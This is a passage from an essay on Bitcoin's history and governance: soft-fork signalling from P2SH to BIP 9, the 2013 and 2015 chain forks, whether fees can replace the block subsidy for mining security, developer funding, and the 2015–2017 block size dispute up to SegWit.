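This immediately raised the question of whether miners were voting. The developer Amir Taaki told users that they were. Gregory Maxwell, another developer, insisted that the count only measured readiness. He pointed out that if every miner decided to keep the subsidy at 50 bitcoins forever, nodes would ignore them. That is true of a hard fork, but P2SH was a soft fork, and Dashjr reasonably answered that it would protect nobody if miners declined to enforce it. Dashjr also complained that the standard software added Andresen's mark automatically,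 so a miner who did nothing counted as a supporter. In fiatjaf's view, Andresen's version beat a better one because of this default and because his code was already merged.

Despite the default, the largest pool did not signal. DeepBit had over 30% of the hashrate, and its operator, known as Tycho, refused, writing, "I don't want to become the single entity to decide on this." Notland and colleagues quote a second reason from the same weeks. Tycho did not want to be the first to adopt P2SH after receiving three messages from Andresen in two days about new bugs in it. This reluctance is close to what Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia, combined with a reasonable worry about quality.

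Andresen complained that one person had enough hashrate "to veto any change", which was nearly right. Without DeepBit, 550 of the remaining 700 or so blocks, almost four-fifths, had to carry a mark supporting P2SH. Too few did, so the developers moved the count to 15 March and enforcement to 1 April. Support had passed 70% by mid-March, and P2SH took effect on 1 April.

The transition was untidy. Some people were running a test version with the February date still in it, and their nodes got stuck when a miner included a transaction that broke the rule. BitMEX reports that miners who hadn't upgraded kept producing invalid blocks for several months. P2SH also had to stay compatible with old nodes, which capped any single piece of data in a script at 520 bytes, so a P2SH condition can list at most 15 keys.

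### The split of March 2013

In February 2013 the developers released version 0.8.0, without intending to change a consensus rule. The new version replaced Berkeley DB, where nodes kept their records, with a faster database called LevelDB.

Berkeley DB places a "lock" on each record it is about to alter, and Bitcoin's settings allowed about 10,000 locks at a time. On 11 March a miner produced block 225,430, which altered the records of more than 5,000 transactions and needed two locks for each. Nodes on version 0.8 accepted the block, but many older nodes ran out of locks and rejected it. Andresen (2013) wrote in *BIP 50*, the official post-mortem, that the lock setting "implicitly had become a network consensus rule", and an unreliable one, because the number of locks a block needed varied from node to node. There had been a warning a year earlier, when *Large blockchain re-orgs can fail*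 (2012), a bug report, described nodes left with the wrong P2SH date running out of the same locks when they tried to switch chains.

About 60% of the hashrate was on the new chain. Andresen at first leaned towards telling everyone else to upgrade, writing that the "first rule of bitcoin" was that the majority of hashrate wins. Dashjr and Pieter Wuille saw that this was the wrong remedy because version 0.8 was in effect a hard fork. Its nodes would return to the old chain if that got ahead, but old nodes would never follow the new one. If the new chain stayed ahead, businesses still on old software, including Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, would be left on the minority chain.

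Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* reproduces the developers' chat log. The main developers had agreed to return to the old chain within 39 minutes of Dashjr first calling the problem an accidental hard fork. The operator of BTC Guild, a pool with between 20% and 30% of the hashrate, had just offered to give the old chain a majority by switching to it. If the new chain had two-thirds of the hashrate and BTC Guild moved a quarter of the total, the old chain's share would rise from 33% to 58%. BTC Guild and another pool, Slush, downgraded, and the developers broadcast an alert telling miners to stop using version 0.8. The old chain caught up about six hours after the split began.

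Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013), written the next day, estimated that miners lost about $26,000 from 24 abandoned blocks. Someone also spent the same $10,000 twice at the payment firm OKPay to see if it was possible.

Princeton CITP attributes the rescue to central leadership and thinks a few hours' delay could have been disastrous. Bitcoin Magazine thought Bitcoin would have carried on even if the developers had done nothing, and owners of old nodes would have had to upgrade. Princeton CITP's view is more convincing, particularly because unattended mining machines could have kept extending the old chain for days while merchants accepted payments that might vanish.

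But having few people to persuade can't fully explain the speed. In early 2012 three pools had well over half the hashrate and almost everyone wanted something like P2SH, yet it still took months. DeepBit lost nothing by waiting, and switching risked bugs. In 2013, by contrast, miners on the chain that was going to lose were forfeiting 25 bitcoins with every block, and BTC Guild was big enough to know that the chain it moved to would win. The plan also returned everyone to rules they already had, so ordinary users had nothing to install.

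The developers released version 0.8.1, which kept blocks within the old limit on database locks for two months while they urged people to upgrade, and then dropped the limit. On 16 August a block that needed more locks than the old limit allowed entered the chain and cut off the nodes that hadn't upgraded. Nobody had any reason to defend the old limit, and the hard fork was planned and finished within about five months. BitMEX found no evidence of trouble.

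### A promise to check

Like Berkeley DB, OpenSSL was outside software that had become part of the rules by accident. Nodes used this general cryptography library to read signatures, and in January 2015 a new version began rejecting some signatures that older versions accepted. One node could therefore reject a block that another accepted, even if both ran the same Bitcoin software. *Strict DER signatures* (Wuille, 2015), which became BIP 66, proposed writing the exact signature format into Bitcoin's own rules.

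By then the developers had automated the count. Miners who were ready for BIP 66 labelled their blocks version 3 instead of version 2. Once 750 of the last 1,000 blocks had the new label, version 3 blocks had to obey the new rule. Once 950 had it, nodes that enforced BIP 66 rejected all version 2 blocks.

The count reached 950 on 4 July 2015. About an hour later, a small pool called BTC Nuggets, which hadn't upgraded, produced a version 2 block. This was expected, since miners with 5% of the hashrate find a block about every three hours. The other miners should have rejected it, but F2Pool added four blocks on top of it and AntPool added one, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*. Raystonn (2015) asked on the developers' mailing list whether the network was rejecting the change, in a post titled *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*.

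Roughly half the hashrate belonged to miners who had signalled for BIP 66 but were not checking blocks before building on them. Peter Todd explained why in the same thread. A new block's header, a short summary, arrives some seconds before the miner can download and check the whole block. A miner who waits ten seconds for every block wastes nearly 2% of its time, which matters when margins are thin. So miners had patched their software to start on the next block immediately, trusting that the last one was valid. Tier Nolan added that in this case miners could have checked without the full block, because the version number is in the header.

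Upgraded full nodes rejected all six blocks, and the valid chain soon overtook them. A fork of three invalid blocks followed the next day. Notland and colleagues quote a notice that put the lost income of several large miners at over $50,000. Developers advised people with lightweight wallets, which don't check the rules themselves, to wait for 30 more blocks than usual before trusting a payment.

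A miner that writes "3" on a block is promising that its software will reject other miners' invalid blocks. Other nodes can't check this until an invalid block appears.

### Version bits and the 95% threshold

Ten weeks later, Russell (2015) circulated *Version bits with timeout and delay*, a draft of the signalling method that became BIP 9. Some of the faults it addressed were older than the July fork. Version numbers only go up, so the developers could run just one change at a time, and a change that miners never supported would block all later ones indefinitely. *BIP 9* (Wuille, Todd and colleagues, 2015) replaced the rising number with 29 on-off bits, one for each pending change, so that several could run together.

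Under BIP 9 a change goes through these stages:

1. From a set start date, miners who are ready switch on the change's bit in their blocks.
2. Nodes count the bits at the end of each period of 2,016 blocks, about two weeks. If at least 1,916 blocks have the bit, the change locks in.
3. Nodes wait one more period, then begin to enforce the rule.
4. If the change hasn't locked in by the timeout, normally a year after the start date, it fails. Its supporters have to begin again with a new proposal.

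The two-week wait would have given BTC Nuggets time to upgrade, but it would not have made F2Pool check its blocks. BIP 9 also has no way to verify that miners who signal for a rule will enforce it. The main protection against false signals was the high threshold. Maxwell had said on the night of the fork that the developers knew of this kind of failure and had set the threshold high partly for that reason. Timón (2015), replying to Russell's draft, likewise called a 95% threshold safer because it would lead to fewer discarded blocks.

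The higher the threshold, though, the fewer miners it takes to stop a change. The dates below come from ajtowns, in *bip-activation-history*.

| Change | Signals needed | Share of blocks that could stop it | How long miners took |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2SH (BIP 16) | 550 of about 1,000 | 45.1% | Missed the count of 1 February 2012, passed on 15 March |
| Block number in every block (BIP 34) | 950 of 1,000 | 5.1% | 8 months, to March 2013 |
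| Strict signatures (BIP 66) | 950 of 1,000 | 5.1% | 5 months, to July 2015 |
| Coins locked until a set date (BIP 65) | 950 of 1,000 | 5.1% | 40 days, to December 2015 |
| Relative time locks (BIPs 68, 112 and 113), the first use of BIP 9 | 1,916 of 2,016 | 5.01% | 41 days, to June 2016 |

Under BIP 9, a change cannot lock in during a period if at least 101 of the period's 2,016 blocks (5.01%) lack the bit. A miner's share of blocks varies by chance from one period to the next, so a miner with 5.01% of the hashrate will prevent lock-in in about half of all periods if everyone else signals. To stop the change for good, the miner has to succeed in all of the roughly 26 periods before the timeout. The chance of that is about 50% with 6% of the hashrate and over 99% with 7%.

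The count also doesn't show whether a miner who leaves the bit off objects to the change or just hasn't upgraded yet. The developers had designed it to measure readiness, and it did so tolerably well for uncontroversial changes. But a miner who was ready could still leave the bit off to stop a change or bargain over it. In 2012 Andresen had complained about the power of a pool with over 30% of the hashrate. Under BIP 9, a pool a quarter of that size could hold up a change, as Tycho had been accused of doing.

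## Who pays for mining and maintenance, a question open since 2011

Miners can hold up a change only because they are mining, and they mine because it pays. Nearly all their income comes from the block subsidy, which Bitcoin's rules gradually phase out. By 2011, when the subsidy was still 50 bitcoins, people on the Bitcoin forum were asking what would happen once it was gone, and they called the problem a tragedy of the commons.

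Bitcoin Wiki's *Tragedy of the Commons* summarises the argument that transaction fees will not pay for enough mining. Adding one more transaction to a block costs a miner almost nothing, so miners will accept any fee, and users will offer less and less. Too few miners will then keep mining, and attackers will be able to rewrite recent blocks cheaply.

The mining that Ana's fee pays for protects everyone else's bitcoin as much as hers, so others can benefit without paying. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) calls this the "tragedy of the common chain", although the problem is free riding rather than overuse.

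### The gap between subsidy and fees

The subsidy pays miners 3.125 bitcoins (BTC) a block, or about 450 BTC a day at 144 blocks a day. The next halving, due in 2028, will cut that to about 225 BTC. Miners earned 38.69 BTC in fees over the 2,016 blocks from 14 to 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). That is about 2.8 BTC a day, or 0.61% of the subsidy.

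With bitcoin at about $60,000, its price at the end of that fortnight, miners earn $27 million a day from the subsidy and about $166,000 from fees. If the price stayed there, fees would have to rise to about 82 times their present level to make up for the next halving alone. At 2,000 transactions a block, the average fee would rise from 58 cents to about $47.

Kılıç and Akar (2026), in *Capital Costs Protect the Network*, report that fees have instead fallen over ten years, from about 0.28 BTC a block to about 0.02, while the price of a bitcoin rose from about $400 to $72,000. In dollars, fees grew from about $110 a block to about $1,500, far more slowly than the price. The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025) put miners' revenue at about $17.2 billion and the share from fees at about 1%, down from 7% before the burst of activity in 2024 faded.

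Fees depend on demand for space in a block, not on how much security requires. Suppose a block has room for 3,000 payments and 4,000 people want to make one. Fees rise until 1,000 of them give up. If that happens at $2, miners earn about $6,000 in fees, whether keeping attackers away takes $600 or $6 million. If only 2,900 people want to pay, the fee falls to almost nothing, even if each would gladly give $20 to keep Bitcoin safe. The fee would also fall to almost nothing if the block had room for 6,000 payments, which is one reason the size of blocks became a political dispute.

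Limited block space therefore keeps fees high only when enough people will pay a lot to use it. Kılıç and Akar found that blocks were 98% full between July and October 2026 but brought in only 0.02 BTC each in fees.

### Mining for fees alone

Low fees are one danger, but in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward*, Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues (2016) found another that would remain even if fees were high. The subsidy is the same however long a block takes to find, whereas fees accumulate between blocks until a miner claims them.

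Suppose the latest block took 100 in fees, and 5 more have arrived since. An honest miner builds on that block and earns 5. A less honest one tries to replace it with a block that claims 55 and leaves 50 to attract the next miner, who can earn more by building on the replacement than on the original, which leaves only 5. Carlsten and colleagues call this undercutting.

They simulated miners who learned from experience which strategies were profitable, and in some runs the undercutting grew more and more aggressive and never settled. They proved that, with a wider choice of strategies and suitable assumptions, there is a stable outcome in which miners include only some of the waiting transactions and the backlog grows forever. They also revisited selfish mining, in which a miner keeps a new block secret to get a head start on the next. With fees alone, a version of this is immediately profitable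 for a miner of any size. Under a subsidy, the selfish miner first loses money for about two weeks, which gives everyone else time to notice.

Another result was the mining gap, a period just after each block is found when miners do better to switch off and wait, because there are no fees to collect but electricity still costs money. An attacker who keeps mining during the gap has no competition.

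In the model, every block had room for all waiting transactions. When space is short, each block leaves some paying transactions for the next miner, and Carlsten and colleagues accepted that this would weaken the effects. At present, it might not weaken them much. Kılıç and Akar estimate that a miner who finds a block immediately after the last one can collect about 0.0045 BTC in fees, and that another 0.0154 BTC arrives over the following ten minutes.

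Kılıç and Akar also estimated when a mining gap would appear. If all of today's machines stayed in use and prices, fees and costs did not change, a gap of 1.6 minutes would appear after the 2028 halving. But miners have to recover the cost of their machines as well as their electricity, so as income falls, fewer of them will buy machines, and those who remain will each earn enough to mine continuously. When miners can come and go, the gap appears only in 2056. If fees grow by 10% a year, it appears in 2044, because a larger part of miners' income then depends on waiting for fees to accumulate. If fees keep falling in bitcoin terms, it does not appear before 2070.

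This is reassuring about the gap but much less so about security. In the 2056 scenario, an attacker in 2070 would need 43% of the hashrate instead of 50%. The fall in miners' total income, to less than 1% of what it is now, would matter more because it would make that 43% far cheaper to buy.

Lee (2026), in *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, looked for signs of misbehaviour in 100,000 blocks around the 2024 halving and found none that was large or lasting. But Lee calculates that once the subsidy reaches zero, cheating can be profitable if it brings in as little as 0.17% of a block's fees. A miner risks about that much by holding a block back for one second, because the chance that another miner finds a rival block in that second is about 1 in 600. At November's fees, 0.17% is roughly $2, compared with about $320 when the subsidy is included.

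### How much security is enough

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, argues that the subsidy would be too small even if it lasted forever. Competition drives miners to spend about as much as they earn, so if a block pays p, the network spends p on mining it. An attacker needs A times the honest miners' computing power, where A is more than 1, for as long as the network would normally take to make t blocks. The attack therefore costs A × t × p. To deter an attack worth V, the payment per block must be at least

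V / (A × t).

In Budish's main case, the attacker makes payments over six blocks, waits six more for the recipients to hand over what they sold, and then releases a longer chain without the payments. This is cheapest with 1.43 times the honest miners' power, or 59% of the total, and takes about 14 blocks. A × t is then 1.43 × 14, or about 20, so miners must earn 5% of whatever an attacker could steal on each block. Deterring a $1 billion theft would take $50 million a block, or $2.6 trillion a year.

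A block currently pays about $190,000, enough to deter a theft of up to $3.8 million. If blocks paid only fees, at November's level, they would deter a theft of up to $23,000. Much larger sums move through Bitcoin every day and nobody has carried out such an attack, so the simple model must leave something out.

Budish's explanation is that mining machines have no other use. If an attack destroyed confidence in bitcoin, the attacker's machines would become worthless, which could make the attack a thousand to ten thousand times more expensive. But this protection works only if a successful attack would make bitcoin's price collapse, and someone who had bet on a lower price would welcome the collapse. The protection could also weaken as the subsidy falls, because unprofitable machines are already worth little.

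Others have responded to Budish. *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, a 2020 paper by Moroz and colleagues, argued that victims could hire computing power to restore the original chain, and that this threat would deter thieves. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) notes that their model has a liquid market in mining power, so victims would have to be able to rent enough of it quickly. In *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails*, Leshno, Pass and Shi (2024) showed that an open network can be economically secure, but they used a new protocol, which Bitcoin would have to adopt. Gans and Halaburda found that an attack could have a negative net cost, since the attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks on the winning chain.

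The simplest defence is a longer wait. If the payments and the wait together last a week instead of two hours, the security cost per block in Budish's model falls from 5% of the value at risk to 0.09%. An exchange can make its customers wait without any change to Bitcoin. Even so, nobody knows how much mining is enough. *Addressing the Diminishing Block Subsidy* (2026), a post on a developers' forum, expresses doubt that fees will ever replace the subsidy but notes that there is no agreed formula for the amount required.

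### Remedies that leave the rules alone

The wiki's first suggestion is the dominant assurance contract, which the economist Alex Tabarrok devised in 1998. Suppose ten exchanges would each gain $30,000 from a month of extra mining that costs $200,000. Together they would gain $300,000, but each would rather the others paid.

1. An organiser offers all ten the same contract, at $22,000 each.
2. If all ten sign, the organiser collects $220,000, pays for the mining and keeps $20,000.
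3. If fewer than ten sign, nobody pays, there is no extra mining, and the organiser gives $1,000 to each exchange that signed.

| | The other nine all sign | At least one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This exchange signs | Gains $8,000 | Gains $1,000 |
| This exchange refuses | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Each exchange does better by signing, whatever the others do, so all ten should sign, and the organiser never has to pay the $1,000. Without the promise of that payment, an exchange that expected another to refuse would have no reason to sign.

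The contract works because every signature is essential. If one exchange values the mining at only $15,000, it will refuse and the contract will fail. If the organiser asks for only eight signatures, an exchange that expects eight others to sign can refuse and gain $30,000 without paying, compared with $8,000 if it signs. Bitcoin has millions of holders, and no organiser knows what security is worth to each of them. The organiser would also have to repeat the exercise every month.

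Bitcoin can already handle the pledges in these contracts, although the wiki presents the contracts as a change to the protocol. A user can sign a transaction that becomes valid only when others have added enough money, and in 2015 the developer Mike Hearn released a crowdfunding program, Lighthouse, that worked this way. The organiser's $1,000 payments would need a separate deposit.

Large holders might instead mine at a loss to protect the value of their bitcoins. The company Strategy held more than 600,000 bitcoins by late 2025. At $60,000 each, they would be worth $36 billion, and an attack that cut the price by a fifth would cost Strategy $7.2 billion. Losing $500 million a year on mining would make sense if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by more than seven percentage points.

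A holder that mines at a loss to protect the network is like a member of Olson's group who is rich enough to pay the whole cost. If there are several such holders, however, each may wait for the others to pay. A holder that mines at a loss will also drive out miners who need a profit, and could end up with enough hashrate to block a soft fork or carry out the attack its mining was meant to prevent.

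### Remedies that change the rules

Lee tested a base fee, a minimum fee and an adaptive maximum block size, and found that together they made cheating less attractive. A minimum fee could be introduced through a soft fork, but miners could get around it by secretly refunding part of the fee.

A charge on holdings, known as demurrage, would make people pay for security even if they never sent a payment. The wiki's example is Freicoin, a currency that combines a constant reward for miners with a charge on all funds, so that the total supply stops growing. In Bitcoin, a soft fork could require anyone who spends an old output to pay a fee based on its size and age. The 21 million cap would remain, but people who never moved their coins would never pay. Spending a coin untouched for ten years would bring one miner a huge fee, giving other miners a reason to undercut that block.

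Permanent issuance is simpler. The rules could stop the halvings at, say, 1.5625 BTC a block, which would create about 82,000 new bitcoins a year, or 0.4% of the supply at the time. Kılıç and Akar call this "tail emission" and note that Monero and Dogecoin already have it. In their model, a larger subsidy improves every measure of security. Carlsten and colleagues thought that designers of new currencies might have to accept permanent inflation. The developer Peter Todd argued in 2022 that the supply need not grow forever, because people also lose coins. If they lost 0.4% a year, the losses would roughly offset the new coins.

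For a holder, 0.4% inflation costs about the same as a 0.4% charge, but the two are very different politically, because permanent issuance needs a hard fork and would break the promise that brought many people to Bitcoin. The wiki calls it a change that "won't be accepted by most bitcoiners".

Bitcoin's way of making decisions is especially ill-suited to lifting the cap on coins to pay miners. Every holder would bear the cost, while the money would go to miners, who would have a motive to exaggerate the danger. The change would protect against an attack that may never come, and nobody can say how much protection is needed. Anyone who rejected the change could keep using a chain with the cap, which would then compete with the new chain for miners. A holder might even agree that 0.4% was a fair price for security and still refuse, for fear that the next majority would ask for 2%. Waiting for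 proof that fees can't pay for enough security could mean waiting for a successful attack, and by then the coins meant to pay for the remedy might have lost most of their value.

### Whether demand will be enough

Many holders see no need for any of this. In *Bitcoin's Programmed Security*, a 2026 article for Fidelity Digital Assets, which sells bitcoin custody and trading, Gray points out that a rising price has so far more than made up for every cut in the subsidy. The number of new coins per block has fallen by 94%, yet miners' average daily income in dollars has risen almost 1,600-fold. If the price doubles every four years, it makes up for each halving, even if fees stay the same.

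The price of bitcoin can't keep doubling every four years indefinitely. Ten doublings over 40 years would take a bitcoin from $60,000 to $61 million and value all bitcoins at about $1,300 trillion, more than twelve times the world's output in 2023. Inflation would account for some of that rise, but not most of it. Gray accepts that neither the price nor fees can be relied on alone. A higher price also gives thieves more to steal, so a level income for miners would have to protect bitcoins of increasing value.

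Gray also argues that attacks would provoke a response. If an attacker kept certain payments out of blocks, the senders would raise their fees and attract more honest miners. This is plausible, but Gray goes too far in claiming that lasting censorship takes about 99% of the hashrate. A miner with a secure majority can refuse to build on any block that contains a forbidden payment, and its own chain will eventually overtake any chain that includes one.

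The optimists are right that there is no emergency. The subsidy will still be about 0.8 BTC a block after the 2032 halving, and demand for block space could grow a lot before the subsidy becomes negligible. But their case depends on that growth, and Bitcoin has no mechanism to raise miners' pay if it doesn't happen.

### Who pays the developers

Maintaining the software costs far less than mining. The research firm 1A1z estimated that Bitcoin Core's developers received about $8.4 million in 2023, or about $1 for every $2,000 of the $17.2 billion that The Block reports for miners. A few dozen people work on Bitcoin Core regularly, and about half a dozen maintainers can merge code. A major release typically credits 100 or more contributors, many of whom made only one or two small changes.

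At first, the Bitcoin Foundation, which businesses and enthusiasts set up in 2012, paid the leading developers, including Andresen. By 2015 it was nearly out of money, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired Andresen and two colleagues. Funding has since spread across companies, including Blockstream, Chaincode Labs and Block's subsidiary Spiral, and charities such as Brink, OpenSats and the Human Rights Foundation. Two investment firms that run bitcoin funds, Bitwise and VanEck, have promised developers a share of the profits.

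These sponsors, many of which have large holdings or businesses that depend on Bitcoin, behave much as Olson predicted. The amounts are small enough for one rich person to make a difference. In 2023 Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, pledged $5 million over five years to Brink through his charity, Start Small. The charity also gave $10 million that year and $21 million in 2024 to OpenSats, which supports many projects besides Bitcoin Core.

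The money seems to cover urgent repairs better than dull or slow work, such as BIP editing, which still depended on one person in early 2024. In 2025, 16 years after Bitcoin Core's release, Brink paid for the software's first public security audit by an outside firm, Quarkslab. Quarkslab found no serious flaw, which suggests that the developers had worked carefully even without such an audit.

Sponsors have little direct control over the rules. A developer paid by Brink still has to convince reviewers paid by other organisations, and node owners can refuse to run the resulting software. Sponsors have more influence over which problems receive attention, because they choose whom to support and can decline to renew a grant. They are also less independent of one another than their number suggests, since Spiral, Brink and OpenSats all receive money from Dorsey or his company. If he lost interest,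 three of the main sources of funding would shrink at once, though these ties don't prove that he has steered the code.

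## The block size dispute, 2015 to 2017

By 2015 the average block was about half full, and the 1 MB limit that Nakamoto had added in 2010 would soon restrict ordinary payments for the first time. Raising the limit required a hard fork, and developers, miners and businesses argued over it for nearly three years. By the end of 2017 the network had adopted a different upgrade, Segregated Witness (SegWit), and a group that wanted larger blocks had split off to create Bitcoin Cash. An agreement to double the limit had been abandoned.

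### What a bigger block would buy and cost

Bitcoin Wiki's *Scalability FAQ* divides a million bytes by 250 bytes per transaction and 600 seconds per block, which gives just under seven transactions a second. BitFury's *Block Size Increase* (2015), an analysis by a mining company, put the average size of real transactions at just under 500 bytes and the practical limit at 3.5 transactions a second, or about 300,000 a day. Visa could handle several thousand a second.

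Delays would start before blocks were full. In the model BitFury used, half of all payments would get into a block within 8.5 minutes when blocks were half full. When demand reached the block size limit, that time rose to 129 minutes. Raising the limit to 2 MB would bring it back to 8.5 minutes.

BitFury also estimated what bigger blocks would demand of a full node.

| Average block size | 1 MB | 2 MB | 4 MB | 8 MB |
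|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions per second | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Network traffic per day | 12.4 GB | 24.8 GB | 49.6 GB | 99.2 GB |
| New storage per year | 51 GB | 103 GB | 205 GB | 411 GB |
| Memory | 4 GB | 8 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Nodes unable to keep up within six months | 25% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

The last row is the least reliable. BitFury had no data on node owners' computers, so it used a survey of PC gamers and warned readers not to take the result for granted. Most of the early losses come from the memory figures, but a node with less memory would still run, only more slowly.

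### Overused nodes or wasted space

As on Hardin's pasture, a miner who makes a bigger block takes the gain while every node shares the burden. The developer Lombrozo (2015) told the mailing list that most nodes had little to do with mining, so the burden of checking was "externalized to the entire network". Many miners didn't check blocks properly, as the fork three weeks earlier had shown. In *Why Satoshi's temporary anti-spam measure isn't temporary* (2015), a thread from the same week, he added that the burden included slower-moving blocks and new security risks as well as equipment.

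The money involved may be small, though. By BitFury's figures, each payment causes about 41 kilobytes of traffic at every node. If bandwidth costs 5 cents a gigabyte and there are 20,000 nodes, the whole network spends about 4 cents per payment, which many senders would happily cover. The better argument for small blocks is that people whose computers or connections couldn't cope with larger ones would stop checking the ledger. *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026) similarly describes the limit as a choice that keeps the cost of a node down but allows fewer transactions.

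Some people, including the physicist Peter Rizun, thought that miners would limit block sizes without being told to. His 2015 working paper described the fear of runaway costs as a "tragedy-of-the-commons"-type failure. A bigger block takes longer to reach other miners, and one of them may find a rival block in the meantime. If an extra megabyte adds ten seconds, the chance of a rival block in that time is about 1.7%, and with a subsidy of 25 bitcoins the expected loss is 0.42 BTC. Spread over the 2,100 payments in that megabyte, the loss is 0.0002 BTC each, so a sensible miner would reject any payment with a lower fee.

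Todd (2013), in *On the optimal block size*, had already disputed an earlier version of this argument. One difficulty is that a pool with 30% of the hashrate competes only with the other 70%, so its expected loss is 0.29 BTC instead of 0.42, and it can mine bigger blocks than its smaller rivals. The loss also shrinks as the subsidy falls and as blocks travel faster. The fee pays the miner for taking a risk, but node owners still get nothing.

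People who wanted bigger blocks thought the limit itself caused waste. The Monetary Future (2015), a blog, compared it to a minimum wage so low that no employer pays less. The limit does no harm until demand reaches it, but then it blocks payments that the sender, the miner and the nodes passing them on would all accept. If it excludes 1,000 people who would each pay up to $2 for a place in a block, and each payment would cost the nodes 4 cents in total, it wastes up to $1,960 every ten minutes. If each payment would cost the nodes more than $2, the limit saves money. Nobody had an estimate of the cost to nodes that both sides trusted, and node owners who could afford bigger blocks couldn't speak for those who would have to drop out.

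People also disagreed about fees. According to *Redesigning Bitcoin's fee market* (2017), one of the main arguments against bigger blocks was the fear that they would leave too little money for security. The paper proposes a solution, which Bitcoin never adopted. Everyone in a block would pay the same fee, equal to the lowest bid the miner accepted. If five people bid 10, 8, 7, 1 and 1, a miner who takes all five earns 5, while one who takes the top three earns 21. The miner would therefore choose to leave space empty, and fees would no longer depend on the size of the block.

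### Bitcoin XT and BIP 100

Andresen first suggested a 20 MB limit, then lowered it to 8 MB after Chinese mining pools with slow connections abroad complained. *BIP 101* (Andresen, 2015) proposed that the limit start at 8 MB in January 2016 and double every two years until it reached 8,192 MB in 2036. Full blocks of that size would add over 400 terabytes a year to the ledger. Andresen replied that computers would keep improving, and that the number of nodes was falling mostly because people preferred lightweight wallets and phones.

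The change needed 750 of 1,000 blocks to signal support. Andresen chose 75% so that one large pool could not veto the change, as DeepBit nearly did with an earlier one in 2012. But this change was a hard fork, so a lower threshold made a split more likely.

The other leading developers would not merge it. Notland and colleagues record that Andresen had said in April 2015 that he might have to "throw my weight around". That August, he and Mike Hearn released the change in a rival program, Bitcoin XT. *The invisible politics of Bitcoin* (De Filippi and Loveluck, 2016) describes what followed as a governance crisis. The most popular Bitcoin websites banned some of XT's supporters, and attackers flooded several supporters' services with traffic. Signalling never came close to 75%, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 101 (Increase Block Size)*. Hearn quit Bitcoin in January 2016.

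Miners preferred *BIP 100* (Garzik, Harding and Johannsson, 2015), which would have let them vote on the block size limit. An early draft discarded the highest and lowest 20% of votes and set the limit to the lowest remaining vote. Bitcoin Magazine reported that this rule was open to a "21 attack", in which 21% of miners could push the limit down as far as they liked. But Garzik wanted increases to be hard because many developers feared that big pools would otherwise vote for blocks too large for small pools to handle.

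Support for BIP 100 passed 60% of blocks. Notland and colleagues count this as a near miss against a 75% threshold, which overstates how close it was. CoinDesk's *Support Grows for BIP 100 Bitcoin Block Size Proposal* pointed out in August 2015 that the marks miners put in blocks to support BIP 100 would not trigger a fork, unlike votes for XT. The threshold also kept changing. BitFury described a draft that needed 90% of 12,000 blocks, and a reviewer of Garzik's *BIP 100 specification* (2015) had to ask whether the figure was 80% or 95%. The marks show that most miners wanted a say over the limit, but not that 60% would have risked a split to get it.

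### Classic, Hong Kong and Unlimited

Bitcoin Classic proposed a much smaller change. *BIP proposal* (Andresen, 2016) set out a single increase to 2 MB, again with a 75% activation threshold, and 28 days' notice. De Filippi and Loveluck put the share of the network's nodes running Classic at a quarter. However, nodes are cheap to run in bulk, and Classic needed the support of miners to activate the increase.

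On 21 February 2016, at a meeting in Hong Kong, several large pools agreed to run only software compatible with Bitcoin Core's rules. In return, a few Core contributors promised to write code for a hard fork to about 2 MB within three months of the release of Segregated Witness (SegWit), another upgrade. The agreement ended Classic's chances of adoption. But the contributors had signed as individuals and could not commit the project. SegWit came out in October instead of April, and Bitcoin Core never merged a hard fork. Many miners felt cheated, and many developers who hadn't attended the meeting thought nobody had the right to make the promise.

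Some of the disappointed miners turned to Bitcoin Unlimited, which removed the common limit on block size. Each node's owner chose the largest block the node would accept immediately, and how many blocks miners had to build on top of a larger one before the node would accept it. A node set to 1 MB and a depth of four would reject a 2 MB block, then accept it once miners had built four more on top. Supporters called this "emergent consensus". It made block size something like relay policy, except that nodes with different settings could have different records of which payments had gone through.

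In January 2017 a mining pool running Bitcoin Unlimited produced a block 23 bytes over 1 MB. The rest of the network rejected it, and the pool lost about 13 bitcoins. In March, attackers used a bug to crash a large share of Unlimited's nodes. Even so, more than a third of the hashrate signalled support for it that spring.

### How SegWit works

Lombrozo, Lau and Wuille (2015), in *BIP 141*, proposed moving each transaction's signatures into a separate structure, the witness.

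The original purpose was to fix a fault called malleability. A transaction's ID used to be a hash of everything in it, including the signatures, and someone could alter the form of a signature without invalidating it. The payment would still go through, but under a different ID.

This caused trouble for anyone building one unconfirmed transaction on another. Suppose Ana and Ben want to put money into a joint account that needs both their signatures. Before they fund it, they want to sign a second transaction that returns the money later. This refund has to include the funding transaction's ID, but that ID doesn't exist until both have signed the funding transaction. If Ana signs first, Ben can lock up her money and refuse to sign the refund. SegWit calculates the ID without the signatures, so they can sign the refund before they sign the funding transaction. The Lightning Network, a system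 for making many small payments without putting each one in a block, depends on chains of transactions like these.

Dashjr worked out how to introduce SegWit as a soft fork. Upgraded nodes send the witness separately, and the miner puts a hash of all the witness data into the transaction that pays the block subsidy. Old nodes don't receive the witness and treat SegWit coins as spendable by anyone, so they accept any otherwise valid block that moves those coins.

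Old nodes also don't count the witness towards the 1 MB limit, which left room for bigger blocks. SegWit replaced the limit for upgraded nodes with a rule on weight:

3 × (size without witness) + (total size) ≤ 4,000,000.

A byte of ordinary data therefore counts four times and a byte of witness data once. A block could hold 2,500 transactions of 400 bytes each under the old rule. If 240 bytes of each transaction are signatures, its weight under the new rule is 3 × 160 + 400 = 880, so 4,545 fit in a block of 1.82 MB. An old node receives only 727,200 bytes of that block. The limit is still 1 MB for a block with no witness data, but a block made almost entirely of witness data could approach 4 MB.

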